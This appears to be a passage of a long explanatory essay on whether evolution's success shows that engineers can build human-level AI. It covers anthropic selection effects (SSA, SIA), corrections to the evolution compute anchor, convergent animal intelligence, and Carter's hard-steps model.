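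Both rules assume that we are ordinary inhabitants of an old, empty galaxy. SIA tends to undermine that assumption too, through Bostrom's simulation argument. If a computer simulation of a brain can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could run simulations containing vastly more people with our experiences than ever lived outside one. Without SIA, you can simply doubt that anybody ever runs such simulations, but SIA turns even a small initial credence that somebody does into a very high one, because there would then be so many observers like us.

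This changes which hypotheses SIA favours in the evolutionary argument. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of the matter suitable for building computers, having more of them adds hardly any simulated people. SIA therefore wouldn't count against intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. The same reasoning also supports AI independently of evolution, since advanced AI would make it easier for civilisations to run huge simulations. Shulman and Bostrom still conclude that every known use of SIA leaves Hard Intelligence with a negligible probability, provided that you initially gave easier evolution a real chance.

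### Objections to the two rules

Many philosophers think SIA supports conclusions it shouldn't. Bostrom illustrated this with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two, one with a trillion trillion observers and one with a trillion times as many. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the two. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely. It seems absurd that she could settle a question in physics without an experiment.

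The absurdity gets worse with infinite populations. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to certainty. No experiment could then change your mind. They say that people who accept such consequences elsewhere can accept them here and will find the evolutionary argument well supported. People who want their opinions to depend more on evidence will have to do without SIA. In his talk, Shulman makes a similar point, calling the SIA case for easy evolution "almost an a priori argument" that overwhelms nearly any starting opinion, whatever the data.

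Defenders of SIA can point out that infinity is also a problem for SSA, which needs a measure to define what fraction of an infinite population is like us. They can also argue that the philosopher is reasoning just as a person does when the radio show phones, and point out that SSA leads to conclusions at least as strange.

The best known of these is the Doomsday Argument. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If you are a random sample of all the humans who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the final total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. So you should expect humanity to end soon. SIA avoids this conclusion because it gives a future with a thousand times as many people a thousand times the weight, which exactly cancels the effect. Dennis Dieks and Ken Olum defended SIA partly for this reason.

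Bostrom described an odder case, in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam would be an extremely atypical human if billions came after him, so SSA implies that he should expect the deer. If the deer's prior chance of appearing is one in a million, and ten billion people will exist if it doesn't appear, the odds in favour of the deer are about 5,000 to 1. Adam seems able to make a deer appear by making a resolution. Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, later argued for SIA over SSA in the essay series *SIA > SSA*, partly because of cases like this.

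SSA's other weakness is that it doesn't specify the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, if the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the chance of heads at one half instead of raising it to 100/101.

The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. If the class includes every animal that has experiences, whether or not it can wonder about its origins, then under Hard Intelligence almost all of its members live on planets where nobody ever becomes intelligent, and members like us are about 10<sup>1000</sup> times rarer than under Non-hard Intelligence. SSA would then favour easy evolution as strongly as SIA does, so its neutral result depends on excluding animals that cannot wonder about their origins.

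Making the class too narrow causes the opposite problem. In a big enough universe, someone will make almost any observation, by chance or through a faulty instrument. If your class contains only beings with exactly your observations, every theory on which one such being exists fits your evidence perfectly, so scientific evidence can hardly favour one theory over another. In the echolocation example, finding bats would give you no information.

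In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom allowed people some freedom in choosing the reference class, much as they have in choosing their starting probabilities. He also proposed sampling from moments of observers' lives rather than from whole observers. Shulman's talk uses a simpler version he calls "SSA-civs", in which you treat your planet as a random sample of the planets with civilisations. This is a natural choice for studying evolution, and it stops populous civilisations from counting for more than small ones, but someone who prefers another class could fairly ask why this one is correct. Under SIA the problem mostly goes away, because the advantage a larger class gets from having more members exactly offsets the disadvantage of your being a smaller part of it.

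*Antropocentric Bias* questions whether observers are special in this kind of reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie imagined giving emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one. The paper replaces the people with green balls from a small group and a large one. A ball of unknown origin still probably came from the larger group, so the intuition doesn't depend on observers. This is a good reason to accept sampling within a world whose contents are settled. It doesn't help much with God's Coin Toss or with evolution, because in those cases only one of the two populations ever exists, and the dispute is about how to compare them.

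One could try to use bets to decide between the rules. Suppose God offers everyone he has created a ticket for 60 pence that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, before they know their room numbers. If they all buy, ten people lose 60 pence each after heads, or £6 in total, and a thousand people gain 40 pence each after tails, or £400. People who follow SIA will buy. People who follow SSA will refuse because they think tails is only 50% likely, even though the bet would make the group richer on average. Shulman's talk gives collective betting as one motive for SIA.

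The reply is that the group does well because more people bet when the coin lands tails, which may have nothing to do with how likely tails was. Stuart Armstrong has argued that the right bet depends on what the bettors care about. Those who want to maximise total winnings will act as if they accepted SIA, and those who care about average winnings will act as if they accepted SSA. If he is right, betting can't show which rule gives the true probability, and there may be no such probability. That would be a problem for the evolutionary argument, which requires an estimate of how hard intelligence was to evolve, not only a way to bet on it.

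### Adding luck to the evolution anchor

These disputes also affect estimates of how much computation engineers would need. Cotra's evolution anchor, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, counts the computation done by animals on one planet, but if intelligence rarely evolves, rerunning evolution might take many planets' worth. The online question *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this possibility. It also raises the worry that nobody can put a limit on the correction, which would make the anchor useless as an upper bound.

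According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Ege Erdil found a way to limit this selection effect, using an observation by John Schulman and Hanson's work on grabby aliens. Schulman observed that running many independent searches and picking the luckiest is much less useful than running one search for longer. Evolution on one planet can't build on progress made on another. If two steps each have a one in a thousand chance of happening on a planet, it takes about a million planets to find one where both happened. But if you could copy a planet as soon as the first step happened there, you would need only about a thousand tries for each step, or two thousand in total. Moravec's argument about building a design from separate assemblies depends on the same arithmetic.

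Erdil's version relies on running a simulation for longer instead of running more copies. If a planet must complete *n* very unlikely steps in sequence, its chance of doing so in a given time grows with the *n*th power of that time. With ten steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand. The Sun's ageing doesn't limit a simulated Earth, so engineers can run it for as long as they can power the computers.

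To quantify this, the discussion uses the estimate from Hanson's model that grabby civilisations start about a billion light years apart, and estimates that each region of that size contains about 10<sup>20</sup> planets. So life on any one planet had about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of producing such a civilisation. To compensate, an engineer has to run the simulation about 10<sup>20/*n*</sup> times as long. The table applies this factor to Cotra's total.

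| Unlikely steps | Extra computation, in orders of magnitude | Evolution anchor after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10<sup>61</sup> FLOP |
| 2 | 10 | 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP |
| 10 | 2 | 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP |

Ahuja and Schmidt say that Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. They report Erdil's correction as up to six orders of magnitude, which is close to the figure for three steps. The calculation in the online discussion uses ten steps and gives a factor of only a hundred.

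The figure of 10<sup>20</sup> planets looks like an overestimate. The observable universe has a volume of about 400,000 cubic billion light years and probably holds fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> stars, so a region of one cubic billion light years should contain around 10<sup>18</sup> stars or fewer. Reducing the figure by two orders of magnitude lowers the correction for six steps only from 3.3 orders of magnitude to 3. A separate estimate from Cook's best-fitting world is similar. Its five steps would take 375 billion years on average, about seventy times as long as a planet like the Earth stays habitable, so the correction is about two orders of magnitude.

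These modest numbers depend on Hanson's model, as Ahuja and Schmidt stress. The model assumes that grabby civilisations exist at a certain density, which keeps the odds from falling below about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. That assumption fails if there are no other civilisations for enormous distances. Under Hard Intelligence with ten steps, the same formula gives a correction of a hundred orders of magnitude. The online questioner raised this objection, noting that an infinite universe could contain arbitrarily many failed planets, so any correction that keeps growing with their number has no upper limit.

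Erdil also gave an argument for making no correction. He thought that the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed in the last ten million years or so, which on Hanson's model is too short a time to have included a very unlikely step. If so, the very unlikely steps all came earlier, and engineers don't need to repeat them. The argument depends on evidence about evolutionary timing and on the doubtful assumption that nothing important about intelligence was already present in the brains of early apes.

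One participant in the online discussion suggested that good and bad luck might cancel out, since evolution could also have been unusually slow on Earth, which would make the evolution anchor too high. He proposed a 10% chance that the estimate should be ten times larger and a 10% chance that it should be ten times smaller. Someone replied that the absence of visible alien civilizations is evidence against bad luck. If the whole Great Filter is behind us, evolution on Earth must have been very lucky at some point. But the luck might all have come at the origin of life, which would not change the anchor because it starts with the first nervous systems.

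A correction of two to seven orders of magnitude is not unusually large compared with the other uncertainties in the anchor, but it does make a literal rerun of evolution less feasible. With a correction for six steps, a supporter who needed a search ten billion times more efficient than natural selection would instead need one about twenty trillion times more efficient. In 2026, however, Astral Codex Ten judged that the forecast in Cotra's report was about twenty years too late. Her forecast relied mostly on her other anchors, so this is no evidence that evolution was easy, but it does suggest that AI developers were never going to need anything like evolution's total computation.

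### How much is left of the argument

Someone who can't decide between SSA and SIA might average them. Suppose you start out thinking Hard and Non-hard Intelligence are equally likely, and you are sure the universe is vast. SSA leaves Hard Intelligence at 50% and SIA reduces it to almost nothing, so trusting each rule equally gives about 25%. Suppose you also think engineers have an 80% chance of success if intelligence was non-hard to evolve and a 20% chance if it was hard. Their overall chance then rises from 50% to 65%. Averaging rival rules of reasoning is controversial, and the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. But unless you reject SIA completely, the selection effect only weakens the evolutionary argument.

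Chalmers came to a similar view in his 2012 reply to commentators. He accepted that we can't dismiss extraordinary luck as improbable here, as we normally can, so the inference from evolution's success to the success of artificial evolution is in question. He was "fairly sympathetic" to SIA, because there would be many more intelligent beings if intelligence were easy to evolve. He also agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that the selection effect doesn't undercut the evidence from the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses, though he added that the issues are not clear-cut.

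Chalmers still thought the evolutionary argument was worth taking seriously, but he gave it "a secondary role" behind emulation because of doubts about luck and the complexity of evolutionary history. Someone who fully accepted SIA would not need to demote the argument because of luck, so his ranking suggests that he was sympathetic to SIA but far from relying on it.

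## Evidence from other animals and from evolutionary timing

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved on Earth at least once, among our own ancestors, while the planet was still habitable, but not that clever animals also evolved on other branches of the tree of life, or that our ancestors became intelligent when they did. We could have been here however those things had turned out, so they are evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. This evidence matters most to people who accept SSA, because SIA favours easy evolution almost regardless of what the fossils show.

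### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to intelligence, using animals whose lineages split from ours long ago.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with us | Some of their abilities |
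|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Octopuses are the most informative case, because the ancestor they share with us was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, from which earthworms also descend. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have.

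A rough calculation shows how much a second success matters. Suppose the animal kingdom has about thirty main branches besides ours, and each has a one in ten chance of evolving complex learning and tool use under one hypothesis, but a one in a million chance under another. Observers find at least one success under both hypotheses, because their own ancestors must have succeeded. But the chance of finding a success in another branch is about 96% under the first hypothesis and about one in 33,000 under the second. So finding these abilities in octopuses multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 30,000.

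This rules out only some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom treat our confidence that it was hard as the sum of our confidence in each of those ways. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it was hard, divided equally among three possible unlikely steps: evolving the first neurons, getting from a worm's brain to a crow's, and getting from a crow's brain to ours. Crows and octopuses are strong evidence against the second possibility. If this person drops it altogether and rescales the remaining probabilities, the chance that intelligence was hard to evolve falls from 50% to 40%.

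### Bird brains and mammal brains

Similar behaviour can come from very different brains, so it helps to compare the brains too. Mammals do much of their perceiving and reasoning with the cortex, a layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no such sheet and rely on other parts of the pallium, the upper region of the forebrain, where the neurons mostly form clusters. Sensory signals still pass through a similar series of stages in both, and biologists have long argued about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

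Three papers in the February 2025 issues of *Science* bear on the argument. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues labelled neurons as they formed in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos, and measured which genes individual cells were using. Neurons at equivalent positions in the sensory circuit differed between species in when they formed and in which region of the embryonic brain, as one would expect if the lineages had evolved the same circuit independently.

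Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared a catalogue of the chicken's cell types with data from mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region are also similar, but those in the rest of the pallium have diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues trained neural networks on the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and found that some excitatory neurons in birds closely resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

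Birds and mammals thus seem to have started with many of the same components and separately assembled them into similar circuits. This strengthens the argument from convergence, because crows and apes have similar circuits as well as similar behaviour. But the comparison can't show whether the components themselves took extraordinary luck to evolve, since both lineages inherited them.

### Luck that the clever animals share

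These animals all live on the same planet and descend from the same early animals, so a lucky event that helped one may have helped them all. Shulman and Bostrom are most concerned about the nervous system, which they say evolved only once. Models of single neurons predict how neurons behave well, but might still miss something subtle that was very hard to evolve.

Eyes show how an important inherited feature could be overlooked. Human and octopus eyes evolved separately and differ greatly in anatomy, yet both depend on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on control genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of that ancestor may have made clever brains possible in all its descendants.

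Animal intelligence may also be of a kind that doesn't extend to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that engineers can't easily adapt to other tasks. An octopus may solve problems with a brain design that selection could never develop into human-level intelligence. The more likely this seems, the more Shulman and Bostrom discount the evidence from octopuses and crows.

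No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not mean the last stretch is very hard, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that humans then shut others out by taking over the niche. Biologists still debate whether we drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

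The absence of other species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Suppose clever animals on a planet like ours produce such a species once every 100 million years on average. The chance that a second appears within a million years of the first is about 1%, so the first would almost always spend its first million years alone.

Shulman's talk describes three possibilities that remain given this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from wormlike ancestors. There may be one very improbable step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and ours. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may, by great luck, have had a type of brain that later evolution could easily extend. The dates of evolutionary events help somewhat in choosing among them.

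### Carter's argument from our late arrival

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from our late appearance on Earth that intelligent life is rare. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years. So we appeared about 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.6 billion years.

Carter compared the length of a planet's habitable period with the time that evolution would typically take to produce observers like us if nothing interrupted it. The first depends on how a star burns its hydrogen and the second on mutation and selection, so he saw no reason for them to be similar. He considered three possibilities:

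- Evolution typically takes much less time than the planet allows. Most civilisations would then appear early, and ours didn't.
- Evolution typically takes about as long as the planet allows. This would be an unexplained coincidence.
- Evolution typically takes much longer. Most planets then never produce observers, and those that do usually produce them late, because they have to beat the deadline but seldom beat it by much.

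Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet like ours stays habitable, so the chance of it appearing on such a planet is far below one. Shulman illustrates part of this reasoning by imagining that we had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. That would have been strong evidence that intelligence evolves very easily, so the fact that we appeared later must count somewhat against that view.

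The weakest part of the argument is its dismissal of coincidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends that dismissal using half-lives, the times radioactive substances take to lose half their atoms to decay. Of about 3,000 known half-lives, only 38, or 1.3%, fall between a tenth of a year and ten years, so a timescale picked from that list would rarely come within a factor of ten of one year. But half-lives range from a tiny fraction of a second to many times the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether the plausible times for evolving intelligence vary nearly as much. If they don't, a rough match with the Sun's lifetime is less surprising.

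Carter also applied the observation selection effect to the origin of life, and concluded that finding life on Earth is no evidence of how easily it starts. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains, Whitmire objects that scientists should weigh old evidence as they would have before they had it. Judged in advance, life on Earth was more probable if life starts easily. Whitmire's argument treats the Earth as a planet picked beforehand and then checked, which is much the same as adopting SIA, so it gives people who accept SSA no new reason to change their minds.

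### Picking locks against the clock

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through some hard steps to produce humans, meaning evolutionary changes that are needed for intelligence but have an expected waiting time longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

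Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequences with an example from Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). Someone has an hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, and you hear only about the successes. In Hanson's sample success, the locks took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You could guess which two locks were easy, but the three hard ones took about the same time, although the hardest takes a hundred times as long on average as the easiest of the three.

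If a lock takes a million years to open on average, but we know it opened within a particular hour, it is almost as likely to have opened in the first minute as in the last. Its difficulty therefore has almost no effect on when in the hour it opened. The same is true of hard steps in evolution, so the date of such a step on Earth is nearly useless for judging how hard it was.

The dates do help in estimating the number of hard steps. Suppose that step *i* has a small constant chance λ<sub>i</sub> of happening in each unit of time, once the step before it has happened. If the wait is long compared with the time available, the chance that it happens by time *t* is close to λ<sub>i</sub>*t*. For *n* steps that have to happen in order, the chance that all are complete by time *t* is close to

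λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> *t*<sup>n</sup> / *n*!

The *n*! appears because only one of the *n*! possible orders is the right one. Observers exist only on planets that finished within the habitable period, *T*. To find the fraction of those planets that had finished by an earlier time *t*, divide this expression by its value at *T*:

P(finished by *t*, given finished by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)<sup>n</sup> = *f*<sup>n</sup>

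where *f* is the fraction of the habitable period that had passed. The difficulties cancel, and only the number of steps is left. For the Earth, *f* is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.80. With seven hard steps, 0.80<sup>7</sup> is about 0.21, so 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as ours did.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
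|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | One in 5 billion |

The date at which we evolved is compatible with seven hard steps, hard to reconcile with twenty, and incompatible with a hundred. If intelligence had needed a hundred hard steps, the average planet that produced it would have done so with only about 55 million years to spare, and we had over a billion. Shulman and Bostrom say that this leftover time excludes a history in which our brains took hundreds of separate inventions, each against the odds, and the selection effect made the whole series look like steady progress. Between a few hard steps, ordinary evolution must have been able to produce something like the progress we see in the record.

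### How many steps, and how recent

Carter also showed that successful planets finish the *n* hard steps, on average, after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of their habitable period. Setting this fraction equal to *t*/*T* gives a best guess for *n* of the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about five billion more years, until the Sun ran short of hydrogen. Later climate models cut the remaining time to about a billion years. Watson (2008) put the number of steps below ten, with four as the best guess, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight.

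These numbers depend on climate models. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, and with 1.9 billion left the best guess falls to two or three hard steps. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, say that a longer future would suggest that intelligent life is less difficult to evolve and more common than some had argued. They caution that even a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

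That warning describes the main limit on what the timing can establish. A history with a single step that happens on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> would leave the same dates as one whose single step happens on one planet in ten. So although the model excludes many hard steps, it cannot exclude one enormously hard step.

Evolutionary timing does limit where hard steps can be. They are about equally likely to fall anywhere in the time available. If there were seven, and the last produced us, each of the other six had a chance of 6 in 4,500 of falling within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The chance that any of them did is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split. In a talk, Shulman extends this to the origin of primates, 55 to 85 million years ago. The same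 calculation gives a 7 to 11% chance of a second step, which makes the conclusion weaker but still reasonable.

The simple model assumes that hard steps are permanent, but a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact could wipe out every animal with the innovation. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps on successful planets cluster towards the present. They suggest that the growth of complexity in the past 500 million years may include transitions that researchers have overlooked.

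A long delay between fragile steps gives a catastrophe time to undo them, so observers tend to have histories in which those steps came quickly. If a disaster erased the latest steps once every 100 million years on average, the typical gap between steps would also be about 100 million years. The chance of a second hard step since the split from chimpanzees would then be about 6% instead of 0.8%. A second step that recent would still be unlikely, but evolution in the Cambrian and later periods could have depended on more luck than the simple model allows.

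The model also can't show whether intelligence depended on a single early chance event. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some early designs for a nervous system were much better starting points for intelligence than others, and that whichever appeared first took over every niche. If some kind of nervous system always appeared quickly but a suitable one was rare, most planets would get stuck with a poor design, and the few that got a good one would show no unusual delay. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes a similar possibility, in which events very early in life's history set evolution on a nearly fixed course. If courses that lead quickly to intelligence are much rarer than slow ones, most observers would evolve late even without any hard steps.

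### The case that intelligent life is rare

Carter argued that hard steps are likely, but his argument doesn't measure how hard they were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate their difficulty from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They started with a very broad range of possible waiting times for each transition, treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. They then updated these estimates using the dates, correcting for the fact that humans could observe them only if all four transitions happened within the Earth's habitable lifetime.

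Eukaryotes, for example, appeared roughly two billion years after life did. If the typical wait for such a step were 100 million years, the chance of having to wait two billion would be about one in 500 million, so the data nearly rule out short typical waits. But if the typical wait is ten billion years, ten trillion, or longer, a two-billion-year gap on a successful planet is about equally unsurprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the observed timing never falls to zero, however long the expected wait.

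"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" concludes that the expected waiting times for key evolutionary transitions probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. It also estimates a substantial probability that intelligent life arises on fewer than one habitable planet in 10<sup>24</sup>, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

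However, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed range of waiting times. If the range extends up to 10<sup>12</sup> billion years, the data rule out most waits shorter than about a billion years and leave the twelve orders of magnitude above that almost unaffected. Eleven of those twelve are longer than the Sun's whole life, so long waits come out as more probable mainly because the starting assumptions included so many of them. With a range that stopped at 100 billion years, intelligence would appear much less rare.

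Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that some evolutionary transitions could take extremely long because they may have needed a precise combination of rare events. A chain of 300 amino acids can fold in more than 10<sup>285</sup> ways, and random search would never find a particular one. Proteins in living cells fold within seconds because selection has favoured chains that fold easily, but no selection had yet taken place when life began.

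They think something similar could apply to language. According to one theory, human language depends on an operation that combines two items into a set, and people can repeat it to build sentences of any depth. If that ability needed several genetic changes, none of them useful alone, all of them would have had to spread through the population by chance. Other researchers think that selection built up language gradually, as it did the eye, which would not have required such a coincidence. This dispute matters more for human-level AI than anything else in their paper, because language is the only candidate that is clearly a mental ability.

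The astronomer Charles Lineweaver reviewed the work in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. According to a letter of reply in Inference, he accepts the low odds for Earth but not the conclusion about the universe, because he sees no good reason to think that life elsewhere has to go through the transitions that happened here. His objection is encouraging for engineers, because if other routes to intelligence exist, the luck involved in ours is a poor measure of how hard intelligence will be to build.

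### An Earth that wasn't ready

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that their conclusion could fail if someone explained, without appealing to chance, why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years. Mills and colleagues offer such an explanation in a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*. Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of one, because for most of its history the Earth's surface could not have supported us.

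Mills and colleagues use oxygen as their main example. The air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, by which time bacteria that release oxygen through photosynthesis had changed the atmosphere. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level, and a fire in the open air needs about 88%. By these figures, the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues propose that eukaryotes and animals could also appear only once conditions allowed, so the sequence of events followed changes in the planet rather than a series of lucky accidents.

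If the window for creatures like us opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we appeared only about 27% of the way through it, which isn't late and doesn't require hard steps to explain it. If evolution had needed three hard steps after the window opened, only about 2% of successful planets would have finished so soon. So on this account, the evolution of land animals into people contained very few hard steps and perhaps none.

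Carter's argument has a second support, which is that the candidate steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three reasons why an event can look unique without being improbable:

- Other lineages made the same change and then died out without leaving recognisable traces.
- The first lineage to make it filled the available niche, so later attempts couldn't compete.
- The change altered the planet in a way that prevented a repeat. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, for example, and later filled the atmosphere with it.

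Chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants, illustrate the first reason. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired such structures from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired similar ones about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, no one could have recognised from fossils that this had happened.

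Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable rival to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. They expect telescopes to eventually settle much of the question by examining the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old, Earth-like planets, the early steps weren't hard.

Carter had considered oxygen in 2007, and his reply still has force. He suggested that it accumulated as a by-product of biological steps such as the origin of photosynthesis and sexual reproduction. If those steps were hard, the wait for oxygen was a wait for unlikely events. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had begun, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, and that photosynthesis itself need not have been improbable. They grant that if the planet's changes were unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive.

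Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, objects to both accounts, but his objection depends on the assumption that ours is one of many universes with different physical constants. On that assumption, he calculates that we should expect to find ourselves in a different sort of universe under the hard-steps model and under several models of rising oxygen.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism in the 2025 reassessment has reduced the impact of Hanson's model of grabby aliens, from which Erdil took his correction to the evolution anchor. Other researchers still look for evolutionary bottlenecks. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps that Carter first proposed.

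### Steps towards life and steps towards minds

Most of the disputed steps are about living things and have little to do with thinking, so engineers don't need to repeat them.

| Candidate step | When it happened | What it means for someone building a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | At least 3.7 billion years ago, by most evidence | Nothing, since the machine needn't be alive |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Before 2.2 billion years ago | Nothing, since computers run on electricity |
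| Cells with nuclei | About 1.6 to 1.9 billion years ago | Nothing |
| Sexual reproduction | By 1.2 billion years ago | Little, since a program can combine parts of different designs |
| Animals with nervous systems | About 600 million years ago | Possibly a lot, if a suitable neuron or basic brain plan is rare |
| Human intelligence | Within the past few million years | Possibly a lot, if one lucky change separates us from other apes |

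Hard early steps would support the evolutionary argument. The time Earth will remain habitable suggests only a handful of hard steps in total, so each one in the chemistry of cells leaves fewer for the brain. Shulman makes this point in his talk, and adds that if no hard step lies near the end, human-level AI might follow soon after an AI with the abilities of a mouse or chimpanzee. This reasoning is weaker if one accepts the environmental explanation, because the dates then don't limit the number of hard steps. But the environmental explanation also gives less reason to believe in hard steps at all.

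Convergent evolution can't rule out a lucky step that engineers might struggle to reproduce, either in the earliest nervous systems, which octopuses, crows and apes all inherited, or in the last few million years of human evolution, which no other living species shares. The recent period seems less worrying. Mills and colleagues quote a comparison of many species that found no higher human ability without a precursor in other animals. Tool use, problem-solving and following another's gaze all appear elsewhere in some form, which fits gradual improvement better than a sudden leap. This evidence isn't decisive, since a small genetic change could have had large effects, and language is the ability most likely to have arisen that way.

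We have less evidence about the earliest nervous systems because they left few fossils. However, researchers can dissect their living descendants. If a neuron contains some mechanism that evolution found only by extraordinary luck, an engineer may be able to copy it, as someone emulating a brain would.

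## Whether engineers can do what evolution did

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from problem difficulty still needs support for the claim that engineers won't find it extremely difficult to build. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this support must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Some of it can now come from experience. Researchers have tried to evolve useful things on computers since the 1950s, and in the past fifteen years others have trained neural networks to do many things that only people could do before.

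Comparisons with the rest of nature don't settle whether engineers can do what evolution did. Engineers have built aircraft that fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built a machine the size of a housefly that finds its own food, repairs itself and reproduces. If the premise covered everything evolution does routinely, it would be false on a timescale of decades at least.

### What favours each side

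Evolution took place in the real world, so it didn't need computation to simulate an environment. The real world also tested organisms reliably, because an animal that only appeared to find food would starve. Engineers have to write their own tests, and a search will exploit mistakes in them. In the 1990s the physicist Chris Adami and his students wrote Avida, a program in which small self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. According to *Digital Evolution*, they would leave early versions running overnight and find in the morning that evolution had gone in a strange direction because of a bug.

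Evolution also ran an enormous number of trials, most of them in parallel. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes an estimate of about a trillion generations since life began, which is fewer than the steps a phone's processor takes in an hour. But Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, guessed very roughly that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth.

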